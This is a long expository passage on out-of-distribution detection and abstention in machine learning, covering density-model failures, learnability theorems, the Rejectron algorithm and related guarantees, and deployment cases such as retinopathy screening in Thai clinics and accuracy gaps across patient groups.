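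The test needs a batch of inputs, which is a serious limitation because a classifier usually has to deal with one input at a time. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have the same average density. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs were closer in density to the training average than new faces were, so no threshold on this score could have separated them.

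There is also an objection in principle to relying on typicality, because many small sets besides the typical set contain nearly all the probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider a long run of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. The most likely sequence is all heads, which is not typical. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so neither size nor probability explains why all heads should count as strange.

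Li and colleagues point out that typicality also depends on which quantity one checks. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the average of a sample's coordinates is nearly always within 0.1 of zero, so the origin is typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates are all 1 passes the distance test because it lies exactly √1000 from the origin, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations above zero.

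### The same values in other coordinates

The problem described so far could come from the networks or from the rule for using their densities. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that it would remain even if the density were exactly right, because a density depends on the coordinates people choose to describe the data.

If x follows a standard normal distribution, its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, about 3,000 times lower, so a rule that flags low-density points flags 4. The cumulative distribution function Φ(x) gives the share of the distribution below x. Replacing each x with u = Φ(x) turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.99997. This loses no information, since anyone can turn u back into x.

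To get the density in the new coordinates, divide the old one by the local rate of stretching:

p(u) = p(x) / (du/dx)

The slope of Φ at x is the density at x, so p(u) = p(x) / p(x) = 1. Every value of u between 0 and 1 has the same density, so density can't distinguish x = 4 from x = 0. The typicality test also fails, because every input has exactly the average log density.

The density assigns the same probability to the interval from 0.99997 to 1 as to the interval from 0.5 to 0.50003. Anyone who finds the first more suspicious because it is at the edge is relying on a belief about which differences matter, and that belief is not in the density.

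Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the data almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of one familiar point and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance, as Glow does with its bell curves, therefore doesn't prevent these swaps.

Nobody would choose such coordinates in practice, and that is a fair objection to the argument. But pixel values come from camera sensors, colour processing and resizing, which engineers designed for purposes other than detecting anomalies. In one of the paper's examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white, and almost all the others are spread evenly over a thousand nearly black shades. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but in pixel coordinates white has the same density as each of the nearly black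 shades. A density rule flags only one particular dark grey, which occurs about once in ten thousand pixels.

This extends Smith's argument about models that fail because they leave something out, as the radar receiver did when it recorded a folded delay. Here x and u contain the same information, but which values count as strange still depends on which one is used.

### No guarantee without a guess about the outliers

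Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies even to a detector that models the familiar distribution exactly. If the detector reduces each input to a single score, then except in degenerate cases, some other distribution produces the same scores with the same frequencies, and the detector can do no better than chance at telling the two distributions apart.

For example, each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so a score based on probability is the same for all six. If someone substitutes a die that always lands on 3, each roll still gets that score. A different score could single out 3, but it would not help against a die that always lands on 5. The same problem occurs with continuous distributions. If we take points from a two-dimensional bell curve and flip the sign of one coordinate whenever the two signs differ, half the plane becomes empty, but every point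 keeps its distance from the centre and so its density under the original curve.

The proof implies that a guarantee of good detection needs an assumption about which outliers are relevant. Le Lan and Dinh agree, and describe the second density in a likelihood ratio as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. The proof does not imply that detectors fail on house numbers, or on any other outliers people care about.

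The two papers explain Glow's failure differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to estimation error. Nobody would expect the true source of CIFAR-10 ever to produce a house number, so the true density at house numbers should be zero. Changing coordinates cannot raise a density of zero, so on this view the coordinate argument does not apply, and a perfect estimate of the density would detect every house number.

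A very small error would be enough to cause the failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 impossible ones. If a network moved 1 percent of the total probability from the first group to the second and spread it evenly, each impossible image would become more likely than each familiar one. Yet the average log probability of the familiar images, the usual test of fit, would fall by only 0.01, from about −13.82 to −13.83. With only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01 percent of the probability would have the same effect, and the network would generate an impossible image only about once in 10,000 images.

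This is a plausible account of why Glow assigns high likelihood to house numbers but never generates them. It assumes that the two sources never overlap, which Zhang and colleagues admit is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the pixels would give every image at least a tiny probability. Estimation error is perhaps the more natural explanation for these datasets. But this gives engineers little reassurance, because avoiding the error requires a network to be accurate about images that never occur in its training data.

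### Worse densities that detect better

Li and colleagues found that better density estimates often don't improve detection, which suggests that poor estimates aren't the whole problem. The useful quantity is the probability that an input came from some other source. By Bayes' rule, this depends on p(x | other source) / p(x), and a density fitted to familiar inputs gives only the denominator.

In their simplest example, familiar values follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow N(2, 1). The detector uses the density of N(μ, 1), so it flags values far from μ. Setting μ to 0 describes the familiar values perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Setting μ to −1 describes them worse but gives 0.919, and as μ moves toward minus infinity the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921. The correct density does worse because the outliers are centered to the right of the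 familiar values, yet it also flags values far to the left, such as −3.

The improvement depends entirely on knowing where the outliers are. If they followed N(−2, 1) instead, the correct density would still score 0.855, but the detector with μ = −1 would score exactly 0.5.

With images too, a density that fits the data better can be worse at detection. Li and colleagues took the features that a 50-layer ResNet computes for ImageNet and fitted a Gaussian to each class, which gives the density behind the Mahalanobis distance. They then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the measured covariance with one that treats all features alike, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. They also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces. The flows with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 photographs poorly, and a better fit improved detection up to a certain point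 but made it worse after that.

Part of the reason is that a density can accurately reflect distinctions that are irrelevant to the detector's purpose. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. An accurate density over breeds makes each dog breed 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so dogs look far more anomalous than cats. If the purpose is to notice animals that are neither, the detector should ignore breeds, and a person has to specify that.

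### Diffusion models and pretrained features

Most recent work of this kind uses diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. Engineers add random noise to an image and train the network to recover the original. The reconstruction error is a natural score, on the theory that the network will restore familiar images best.

The one-dimensional example shows why this can fail in the same way as density. If noise with variance 1 is added to the readings, the best denoiser for the familiar source, which has a standard deviation of 1, halves each noisy reading. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar readings but 0.31 on the narrow source, so the unfamiliar readings again look more familiar. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, which often accurately reconstructed pictures of surface textures it had never trained on. As a detector,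 it failed badly on the textures but did reasonably well on plants and animals from iNaturalist.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove the general version in *DUO*. The gap in reconstruction error between unfamiliar and familiar images is the sum of a mismatch term, which is never negative, and the difference in how hard the two kinds are to denoise. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, they have the lower reconstruction error. The paper's detector therefore also measures how strongly the features in an intermediate layer respond to small changes in the noisy image. Over 12 pairs of datasets, its average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

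That is a real improvement, and the detector needs no examples of actual outliers. But it chooses which layer to measure by testing how well each one separates familiar images from copies turned sideways or upside down. This assumes that a layer sensitive to rotation will also be sensitive to new kinds of image. The assumption evidently works on these benchmarks, but this method would probably help less with aerial photographs or microscope slides, which have no right way up.

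Other diffusion detectors depend on the amount of noise. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares its scores at several noise levels to show how much the noise level matters. Barkley and colleagues set their diffusion detector to the noise level that best separated house numbers from celebrity faces, then kept that setting for every other test.

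Their results for a much simpler detector show most clearly how much detection depends on the features. The detector is a Mahalanobis distance measured from one overall average instead of an average for each class. They applied it to features from three sizes of DINOv3, an image network pretrained without labels, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. The formula was the same each time, but the detector worked better with the larger networks because the unfamiliar images lay farther from the average.

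## An impossibility theorem and an algorithm with a guarantee

Larger pretrained networks detect unfamiliar images better in tests, but tests don't guarantee performance on other inputs. Theorists have had guarantees for ordinary classifiers for decades. If new inputs come from the same source as the training data, a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest rate that any classifier of its type can reach, given enough examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors cannot, in general, have a guarantee of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues published an algorithm in 2020 that can abstain and has a guarantee for any test inputs, including ones that an adversary picks. The two results are compatible because the algorithm receives more information and has a different task.

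### What it means to learn a detector

Fang and colleagues study a setting where the training data contain only familiar inputs. In use, an unknown share α of the inputs is novel. The program should label the familiar inputs and flag the novel ones, so its errors include wrong labels, false alarms and novel inputs that it fails to flag.

A situation is a pair of sources, one familiar and one novel, mixed in some proportion. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if some training method, given n training examples, brings the error rate to within ε(n) of the best its type of classifier can achieve, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to hold for every situation in the collection, because we can't tell from the training data which one will arise.

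Suppose a fifth of genuine coins and a fifth of foreign coins weigh 5.1 grams on the machine's scale, and the two kinds share no other weight. If 10 percent of the coins in use are foreign, accepting the 5.1-gram coins causes errors on 2 percent of all coins, and rejecting them causes errors on 18 percent. If 90 percent are foreign, the two error rates are reversed. The machine has trained only on genuine coins, so its training data are the same in both cases, and more genuine coins would not help. Whether it learns to accept or reject the 5.1-gram coins, its error rate will be 16 percentage points higher than the best rule's in one of the two cases. If it accepts half of them at random, its error rate will be 8 points higher in both.

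Fang and colleagues prove this in general. If the collection contains every possible situation, no class of detectors can learn it unless all its detectors flag exactly the same inputs. They prove a similar result for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. The moon at Thule may have been a case of overlap, since its folded delay, taken alone, could also have come from a missile.

### When familiar and novel inputs never coincide

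Overlap is perhaps an unfair test, since nothing can separate identical inputs. Fang and colleagues therefore also considered cases where familiar and novel inputs never coincide. Even then, detection is not learnable with most of the classifiers people use.

The proof relies on the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible combination of yes and no. For example, rules that each answer yes inside one interval on a line and no outside it can give all four combinations of answers to two points. They can't give every combination to three points, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

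A finite VC dimension makes the guarantee possible in ordinary learning, but it is an obstacle in detection. Fang and colleagues show that detection is not learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and has no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. Roughly, a class of limited flexibility can't match the boundary of every possible set of familiar inputs.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks and for detectors that put a threshold on their softmax or energy scores, some size of network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

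Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. The simplest learner for a finite set flags every input that was not in its training data. It never accepts a novel input, because novel inputs never coincide with familiar ones. With N possible inputs and n training examples, its expected rate of false alarms is at most N/(en), where e is about 2.718. This bound goes to zero as n grows, but it is useless until n is comparable to N. The theorem therefore permits detection for images but does not show that it is practical.

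### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried a weaker definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every situation. Under non-uniform learnability, the method may keep collecting examples until it has enough for the situation it is in. It must eventually stop, but no limit has to be set in advance.

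The weaker definition isn't enough by itself. Suppose genuine coins can have any weight from 4 to 6 grams except in one narrow gap, and every foreign coin falls in the gap. However many genuine coins the machine has weighed, the gap may be too narrow to distinguish from the ordinary spaces between their weights. A machine that accepts the whole range accepts every foreign coin, while one that accepts only weights it has already seen rejects nearly every genuine coin. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, when familiar and novel inputs are merely separate, no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation. This bound is 25 percent when half the inputs are novel. A similar example, with a class of VC dimension 1, disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension and always contains a perfect detector.

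The difficulty disappears if we know how wide the gap is. If every foreign coin differs from every genuine one by more than 0.1 gram, the machine can safely accept any coin within 0.1 gram of a genuine coin it has already weighed. If we divide the range from 4 to 6 grams into 20 cells of 0.1 gram, the machine can reject a genuine coin only when no earlier genuine coin fell in the same cell. The expected rate of false alarms after n genuine coins is therefore at most 20/(en), or about 0.7 percent after 1,000 coins.

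This works for coins because a weight is a single number. Cutting each of an image's 3,072 values into just two ranges gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Real photographs presumably fall into a tiny fraction of them, so detection may need far fewer examples than this suggests, but that is a further assumption.

Garov and Chaudhuri found other assumptions that work. One is that either source has a smooth density, with a known limit on how sharply it can change. Another is that the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) and have a density there. The method then accepts everything between its training examples. Convexity alone isn't enough in two or more dimensions. If 99 percent of the familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, the polygon through any finite number of them touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses almost all of that 99 percent.

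Fang and colleagues give their own conditions under which detection is learnable. In one case, the class contains a perfect classifier, and the novel inputs cover the whole region that the familiar inputs leave empty, neither too thinly nor too densely. The gap between the error and its minimum then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. In another, there are only finitely many possible familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single classifier is close to the best both on the familiar inputs and against every novel source that might accompany them.

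These conditions all restrict how novel inputs relate to familiar ones, or assume something about the shape of the familiar source that a finite sample cannot confirm. The figure of 0.1 gram has to come from somebody who knows about foreign coins. Zhang and colleagues' proof that no single score works against every alternative also implies a need for such outside knowledge. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and they leave open when detection is feasible for similar collections such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful, suggesting that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack. This is plausible, but it depends on the data and would have to be checked for each application.

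### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject. In this setting, which they call PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from the training source P and unlabelled ones from the test source Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer.

Two rates measure the learner's performance. The rejection rate is the share of inputs from P that fall outside S. The error rate is the share of inputs from Q that the learner answers incorrectly. A PQ learner for a class of rules must be able to make both rates arbitrarily small, with high probability, for every P and Q and every true rule in the class, and the number of examples it needs must not grow too fast.

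Suppose a seed germinates only if the soil temperature lies between two limits, which are the same everywhere but unknown. A grower has records from one farm, where seeds failed at 2, 4 and 6 degrees, germinated at 14, 16, 18 and 20, and failed at 30, 32 and 34. At a new farm she has measured ten soil temperatures (5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 19, 24 and 33 degrees) but planted nothing.

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, first trains an ordinary classifier, h, on the records. For example, h might be "germinates from 14 to 20 degrees". The algorithm then looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. "Germinates from 7 to 29 degrees" fits the records equally well and differs from h on six of the ten new temperatures. Because the records can't determine which rule is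 right, Rejectron rejects all the temperatures on which they differ, those from 7 up to 14 and those above 20 up to 29.

It then looks for another rival on the temperatures it still accepts, and repeats this until the best rival differs from h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. In this example it stops after one rejection. Every interval that fits the records includes 17 and 19 degrees and excludes 5 and 33, so h must be right about those four temperatures.

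Rejectron needs more rounds if every seed in the records failed. Suppose the recorded temperatures were 1 to 6 degrees and 30 to 33 degrees, so that h is "never germinates". The new farm has one reading at 2.5 degrees, five between 8 and 12, and four between 36 and 39, and ε is 0.15. The rival "germinates from 7 to 29" differs from h on five of the ten readings, so Rejectron rejects that range. The rival "germinates from 35 to 40" differs on four, so Rejectron rejects that range too. The best remaining rival is a narrow interval around 2.5 degrees. It differs on one reading in ten, which is less than ε, so the algorithm stops and predicts that a seed at 2.5 degrees will fail, though it may be wrong about that one reading.

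Rejectron uses the test inputs to tell which gaps in the records matter. Without those inputs, it would have to treat all the gaps alike. There is a gap between any two neighbouring failures, so rejecting them all would mean rejecting almost everything, even at the first farm.

An ordinary training routine can find the rivals. With n training inputs and n test inputs, the routine trains on n + 1 copies of each training input, with h's label, and one copy of each test input still accepted, with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on a single training input then adds more errors than disagreeing on every test input could remove.

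### The bound

Rejectron's stopping condition ensures that errors are rare. When it stops, each rule in the class that fits the training data disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs it accepts. The true rule is one of these rules, though the algorithm never has to identify it. Therefore, the inputs that Rejectron accepts and h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the test inputs it was given.

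Rejectron never rejects a training input, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the rejected region is a combination of a limited number of simple shapes. If such a region contains none of n random inputs from P, it probably won't contain many future inputs from P. Apart from logarithmic factors, this limits the rejection rate to about d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

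The exact theorem also covers future test inputs from Q. Let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*. For intervals, where d is 2, ε* is about 0.13 when δ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 examples of each kind. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 26 percent on Q and a rejection rate of at most 13 percent on P. With a million examples of each kind, the limits are about 3 percent and 1.5 percent.

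Actual rates may be much lower, because the theorem covers the worst case. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes, the sum of the two rates cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning from a single source achieves roughly d/n. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

The error rate is also a share of all the test inputs, including those Rejectron doesn't answer. If it answered only a tenth of the inputs, an error rate of 3 percent would mean 30 percent of its answers were wrong. With 10,000 examples, the theorem would allow every answer to be wrong if Rejectron answered a quarter of the test inputs.

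The rejection rate on Q has no separate limit. If the new farm's soil is always warmer than anything in the records, Rejectron may justifiably reject all the data from that farm. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten letters, training on lower case and testing on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant called URejectron chooses what to reject without using the training labels, by finding pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Its simplest version had high accuracy on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals. They also simulated a spammer who finds letters the classifier gets wrong and sends them many times. URejectron rejected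 mostly the repeated letters, because so many copies in one place are suspicious as a group.

### How both theorems can be true

The coins with the narrow gap show how the theorems are compatible. A machine that has weighed only genuine coins cannot find the gap. If Rejectron gets the same genuine coins and an unsorted batch that is half foreign, it can. Let the class contain every rule of the form "foreign inside this interval, genuine outside it". Half the batch lies in a narrow range where no genuine coin falls. The rule that labels this range foreign agrees with all the training data and differs from "all coins are genuine" on half the batch, so Rejectron rejects the range without being given the gap's width in advance.

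One difference is therefore that PQ learning uses an unlabelled batch of test data, while Fang and colleagues require the detector to be ready before any novel input appears. They make the same comparison, treating PQ learning as a version of detection in which test data are available during training.

PQ learning also differs in assuming that each input has one correct answer, given by a rule in a known class. This excludes the 5.1-gram coins, which were sometimes genuine and sometimes foreign. It also requires labels that cover every input. For example, a classifier that labels images "dog" or "cat" has no correct label for an airplane, whereas one that uses "dog" and "not a dog" does.

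Finally, Rejectron doesn't have to detect novel inputs. It may answer one if every rule that fits the training data gives nearly the same answers on such inputs, and Fang and colleagues would count that as an error. It may also answer novel inputs that are rare. If one coin in a batch of 10,000 is foreign, a rival that differs from h only on that coin disagrees with h on a share of 0.0001 of the batch. This is far below ε*, so the disagreement would not lead to a rejection.

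This last point limits what Rejectron could have done at Thule. The moon produced many echoes, and given a large batch of them, Rejectron might have rejected them all if the readings included something that distinguished them from missiles. But a warning system has to respond to the first few echoes.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

PQ learning doesn't require designers to describe the test inputs in advance. This narrows Smith's gap considerably, since the designers at Thule went wrong by failing to imagine an input. The remaining assumptions are mostly about how inputs relate to correct answers.

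The true rule must be the same for P and Q. Suppose the new farm has exactly the same soil temperatures as the old one, but a fungus there kills every seed. If 40 percent of seeds germinated at the old farm, a perfect classifier for the old farm will misclassify 40 percent of seeds at the new one. Rejectron detects nothing unusual, because the temperatures have not changed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the legal definition of an illegal image as an example of a rule that normally stays fixed, though a new law could change it.

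Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a bound that isolates this assumption. For a suitably trained classifier, apart from a small constant,

test error ≤ λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy measures how much more the classifier disagrees with other rules in its class on test inputs than on training inputs. Anyone can estimate it from unlabelled data, although the computation may be hard. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. In the fungus example, the discrepancy is zero and λ is 0.4, because a rule that predicts germination less often makes correspondingly more mistakes at the old farm. Earlier bounds had a third term, the best possible training error, which Stavropoulos shows how to remove. But λ, which expresses Smith's gap as a single number, is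 unavoidable in the worst case, and in general nobody can estimate it without labels from the test source.

Someone also has to choose the class of rules. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong about a share η of the inputs in both sources, no method can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than some constant times √η. When η is 1 percent, √η is 10 percent, so a slightly wrong class can lead to many more errors and rejections than η alone would suggest.

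The test inputs must also be available in time. A site that filters offensive images can publish uploads at once and run Rejectron on each day's batch afterwards, blocking some of them late. A hospital might discover from a group of rejected lung scans that a new disease had arrived, which would be useful even in retrospect. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where uneven rejection would do harm, as with a program that guesses gender from faces and was trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. They would rather collect more varied data or not use machine learning for the task.

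### Rejecting one input or the whole batch

Rejectron also needs a training routine that finds the best rule in the class. For many classes, no known routine does this quickly, so theorists proposed an apparently easier task, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), in which the learner may refuse the whole test set. The learner must accept when the training and test sources are identical. Whenever it accepts, its error rate on the test source must be small.

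*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing whole test sets is no easier than rejecting single inputs if the method has to work for every training source. Under that condition, an efficient way of refusing test sets can be turned into an efficient way of rejecting single inputs.

The new method answers every input when the TDS learner accepts. If the learner refuses, it has distinguished the test source from the training source. Suppose it takes 100 inputs at a time and accepts 99 percent of batches from the training source but only 49 percent from the test source. If the inputs in a training batch are replaced with test inputs one by one, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over the 100 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by half a point or more. That replacement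 gives a test on a single input that distinguishes the sources slightly better than chance.

The method combines many of these weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects regions that contain almost nothing from the training source. It can give any answer in regions that contain almost nothing from the test source, because errors there hardly affect the test error rate. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts, and the method uses the learner's classifier.

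Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard for halfspaces, the rules that divide inputs with one flat boundary. Because of the equivalence, TDS learning is hard for them too. An efficient method for either would also solve the long-standing open problem of how to learn rules made of several alternative lists of conditions. The assumption that a computer can do Rejectron's optimisation is therefore substantial even for very simple classes.

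One of the two known ways around this is to assume that the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a PQ learner for training data with suitable mathematical structure, but its error bound still includes the error of a good reference rule on the test labels.

The other is to let the learner ask for labels. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently, whatever the two sources are, if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It uses these labels to estimate the direction of the boundary very accurately, and then classifies only inputs that are farther from the boundary than the error in its estimate. Next it rescales the remaining training inputs so that more of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process until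 few remain. Asking for a label is a small version of the feedback that Smith allowed for, provided whoever answers knows the truth.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Rejectron works on batches, but many systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. In a model introduced in 2023, "clean" inputs come independently from one source, and an adversary may insert any number of others among them. The learner answers or abstains, and then receives the correct label. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The learner is never told which inputs were inserted.

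Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give nearly the best possible results. Their method keeps the set of all rules that fit the labels so far and measures the uncertainty in that set. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the answer were yes and how much if it were no. If both amounts are large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty. If that answer is wrong, the set shrinks to the alternative with less uncertainty, and the total drops by at least a quarter, so the method can make only a limited number of these mistakes.

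If the learner knows the clean source exactly, then over T inputs, for any positive number β, it makes at most

d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes and wrongly abstains at most 2T/β times on average. For intervals, with T and β both 10,000, that is at most 64 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions, however many of the inputs the adversary inserted. This is a remarkably strong guarantee, but exact knowledge of the clean source is a complete description of what is familiar, which is just what Smith said designers do not have.

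*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works without knowing the clean source for every class with a finite VC dimension. If the adversary has to fix the insertions in advance, the method keeps both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to about T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 of each. Blanchard and colleagues improved this to about √(dT), where d is the VC dimension, or 141 for intervals, again ignoring constants. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every class. The learner therefore does worse without knowing the clean source, but it can still keep both kinds of failure to a small share of a long sequence.

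The adversary can insert any inputs, but their labels must still follow the same rule in the known class. As with adaptive conformal inference, the learner also needs the correct labels afterwards, although a variant needs them only for the inputs it answered. Blanchard and colleagues have in mind a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. The correct branch always becomes known a moment later, and a wrong prediction wastes only a little computation. In a missile warning system, the truth may not become known so quickly, and a wrong prediction can do much more harm.

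Mistakes can also affect what comes next, as when a car takes a wrong turn and meets roads that a good driver would have avoided. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program has recordings of the expert's actions in one environment. From a different environment, it has recordings only of the situations the expert passed through, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands.

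The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches all the recorded actions, along with a small set of rival policies, the validators, that match them equally well. The program follows its own policy while every validator would do the same, and stops at the first disagreement. The number of validators doesn't depend on how long the task lasts. For 1,000 candidate policies without randomness, a million recordings from each environment and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem limits how often the program stops in the original environment to about 10 percent. It also limits the extra loss the program incurs in the new environment before stopping, compared with the expert, to about 10 percent of the largest possible loss.

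Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that meets a blizzard and should pull over. The theorem applies only if somebody has already recorded an expert driving through blizzards. It also includes only costs incurred before the program stops, so it does not cover what happens to a car that has stopped in the snow.

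## Eye clinics and robotaxis after the machine declines

The theorems on abstention mostly leave out what happens after a program declines to answer. Chow assigned every rejection the same penalty, d, and the guarantee for SeqRejectron covers a car only until it stops. But declining may send a patient to a clinic in another town or leave a car standing in a traffic lane. Whether that is better than risking a wrong answer depends on facts about the town or the lane that the program may not have.

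### Ungradable photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the disease early. Clinics in Thailand screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. Nurses assessed the photographs and then sent them to an ophthalmologist, whose reply could take weeks. Google developed a neural network that gives a result within minutes.

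Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the network in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The network rejected about 21 percent of 1,838 photographs as ungradable.

A dark or blurred photograph can hide early signs of disease, so the designers had set a quality threshold below which the network would not give a grade. That threshold suited photographs taken in a dim room, where pupils widen and let more light reach the retina. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. This was a covariate shift, and the detector correctly flagged the photographs as worse. But nurses believed they could see that some of the refused photographs showed healthy eyes, and those refusals frustrated them most.

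A patient whose photograph was rejected by the network had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. The clinics also had to upload every photograph for processing, so a slow internet connection delayed results even when the photograph was good.

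Selective risk doesn't measure any of these consequences. As an invented example, suppose the network refuses 210 of every 1,000 patients, 10 percent of those refused have the disease, and 40 percent never make the second trip. About eight people with the disease then go undiagnosed, just as if the network had wrongly cleared them, but selective risk doesn't count them as errors.

The share of patients affected can also exceed the share of photographs refused. If the network needs a readable photograph of each eye and refusals are independent, 1 − 0.79², or about 38 percent of patients, will have at least one photograph refused. Poor lighting tends to spoil both of a patient's photographs, which brings the share of patients affected closer to 21 percent but concentrates the refusals in badly lit clinics.

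Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a change to the study's rules. Eye specialists would review an ungradable photograph together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic referring the patient automatically. This spares some patients a journey but gives the specialists more work, and the shortage of specialists was a large part of the reason for having the network. In a trial in the national screening programme, which ran until March 2020, retina specialists checked every photograph as a safety measure. That is a very good fallback for a trial, but a permanent service run this way would save the specialists little time.

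### Groups that gain less from abstention

In Thailand, the burden fell on the patients the network declined to assess. Abstention can also do little for a group of patients, or make their results worse, because the classifier is confident about them and wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Doctors commonly treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with a chest tube, so a classifier trained on X-rays may learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. Those patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

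Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion and no tube. The classifier gets 40 of them right, but is confident about only 10 of those. It gets the other 60 wrong, and is confident about 45 of those because it finds no tube. Of the remaining 900 patients, it gets 855 right, and its confident answers include 700 right ones and 5 wrong ones. Answering only when confident raises its overall accuracy from 89.5 percent to 93.4 percent (710 of 760), but lowers its accuracy for patients with an effusion and no tube from 40 percent to 18 percent (10 of 55).

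Jones and colleagues tested for this effect on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five. One collection tested whether classifiers could identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, a task in which they tend to use gender as a clue. There, accuracy in the worst group fell, as in the example. On the X-rays and two other collections, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The effect was mildest on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs on which Li and colleagues tested BART. When the classifier answered half of the pairs instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

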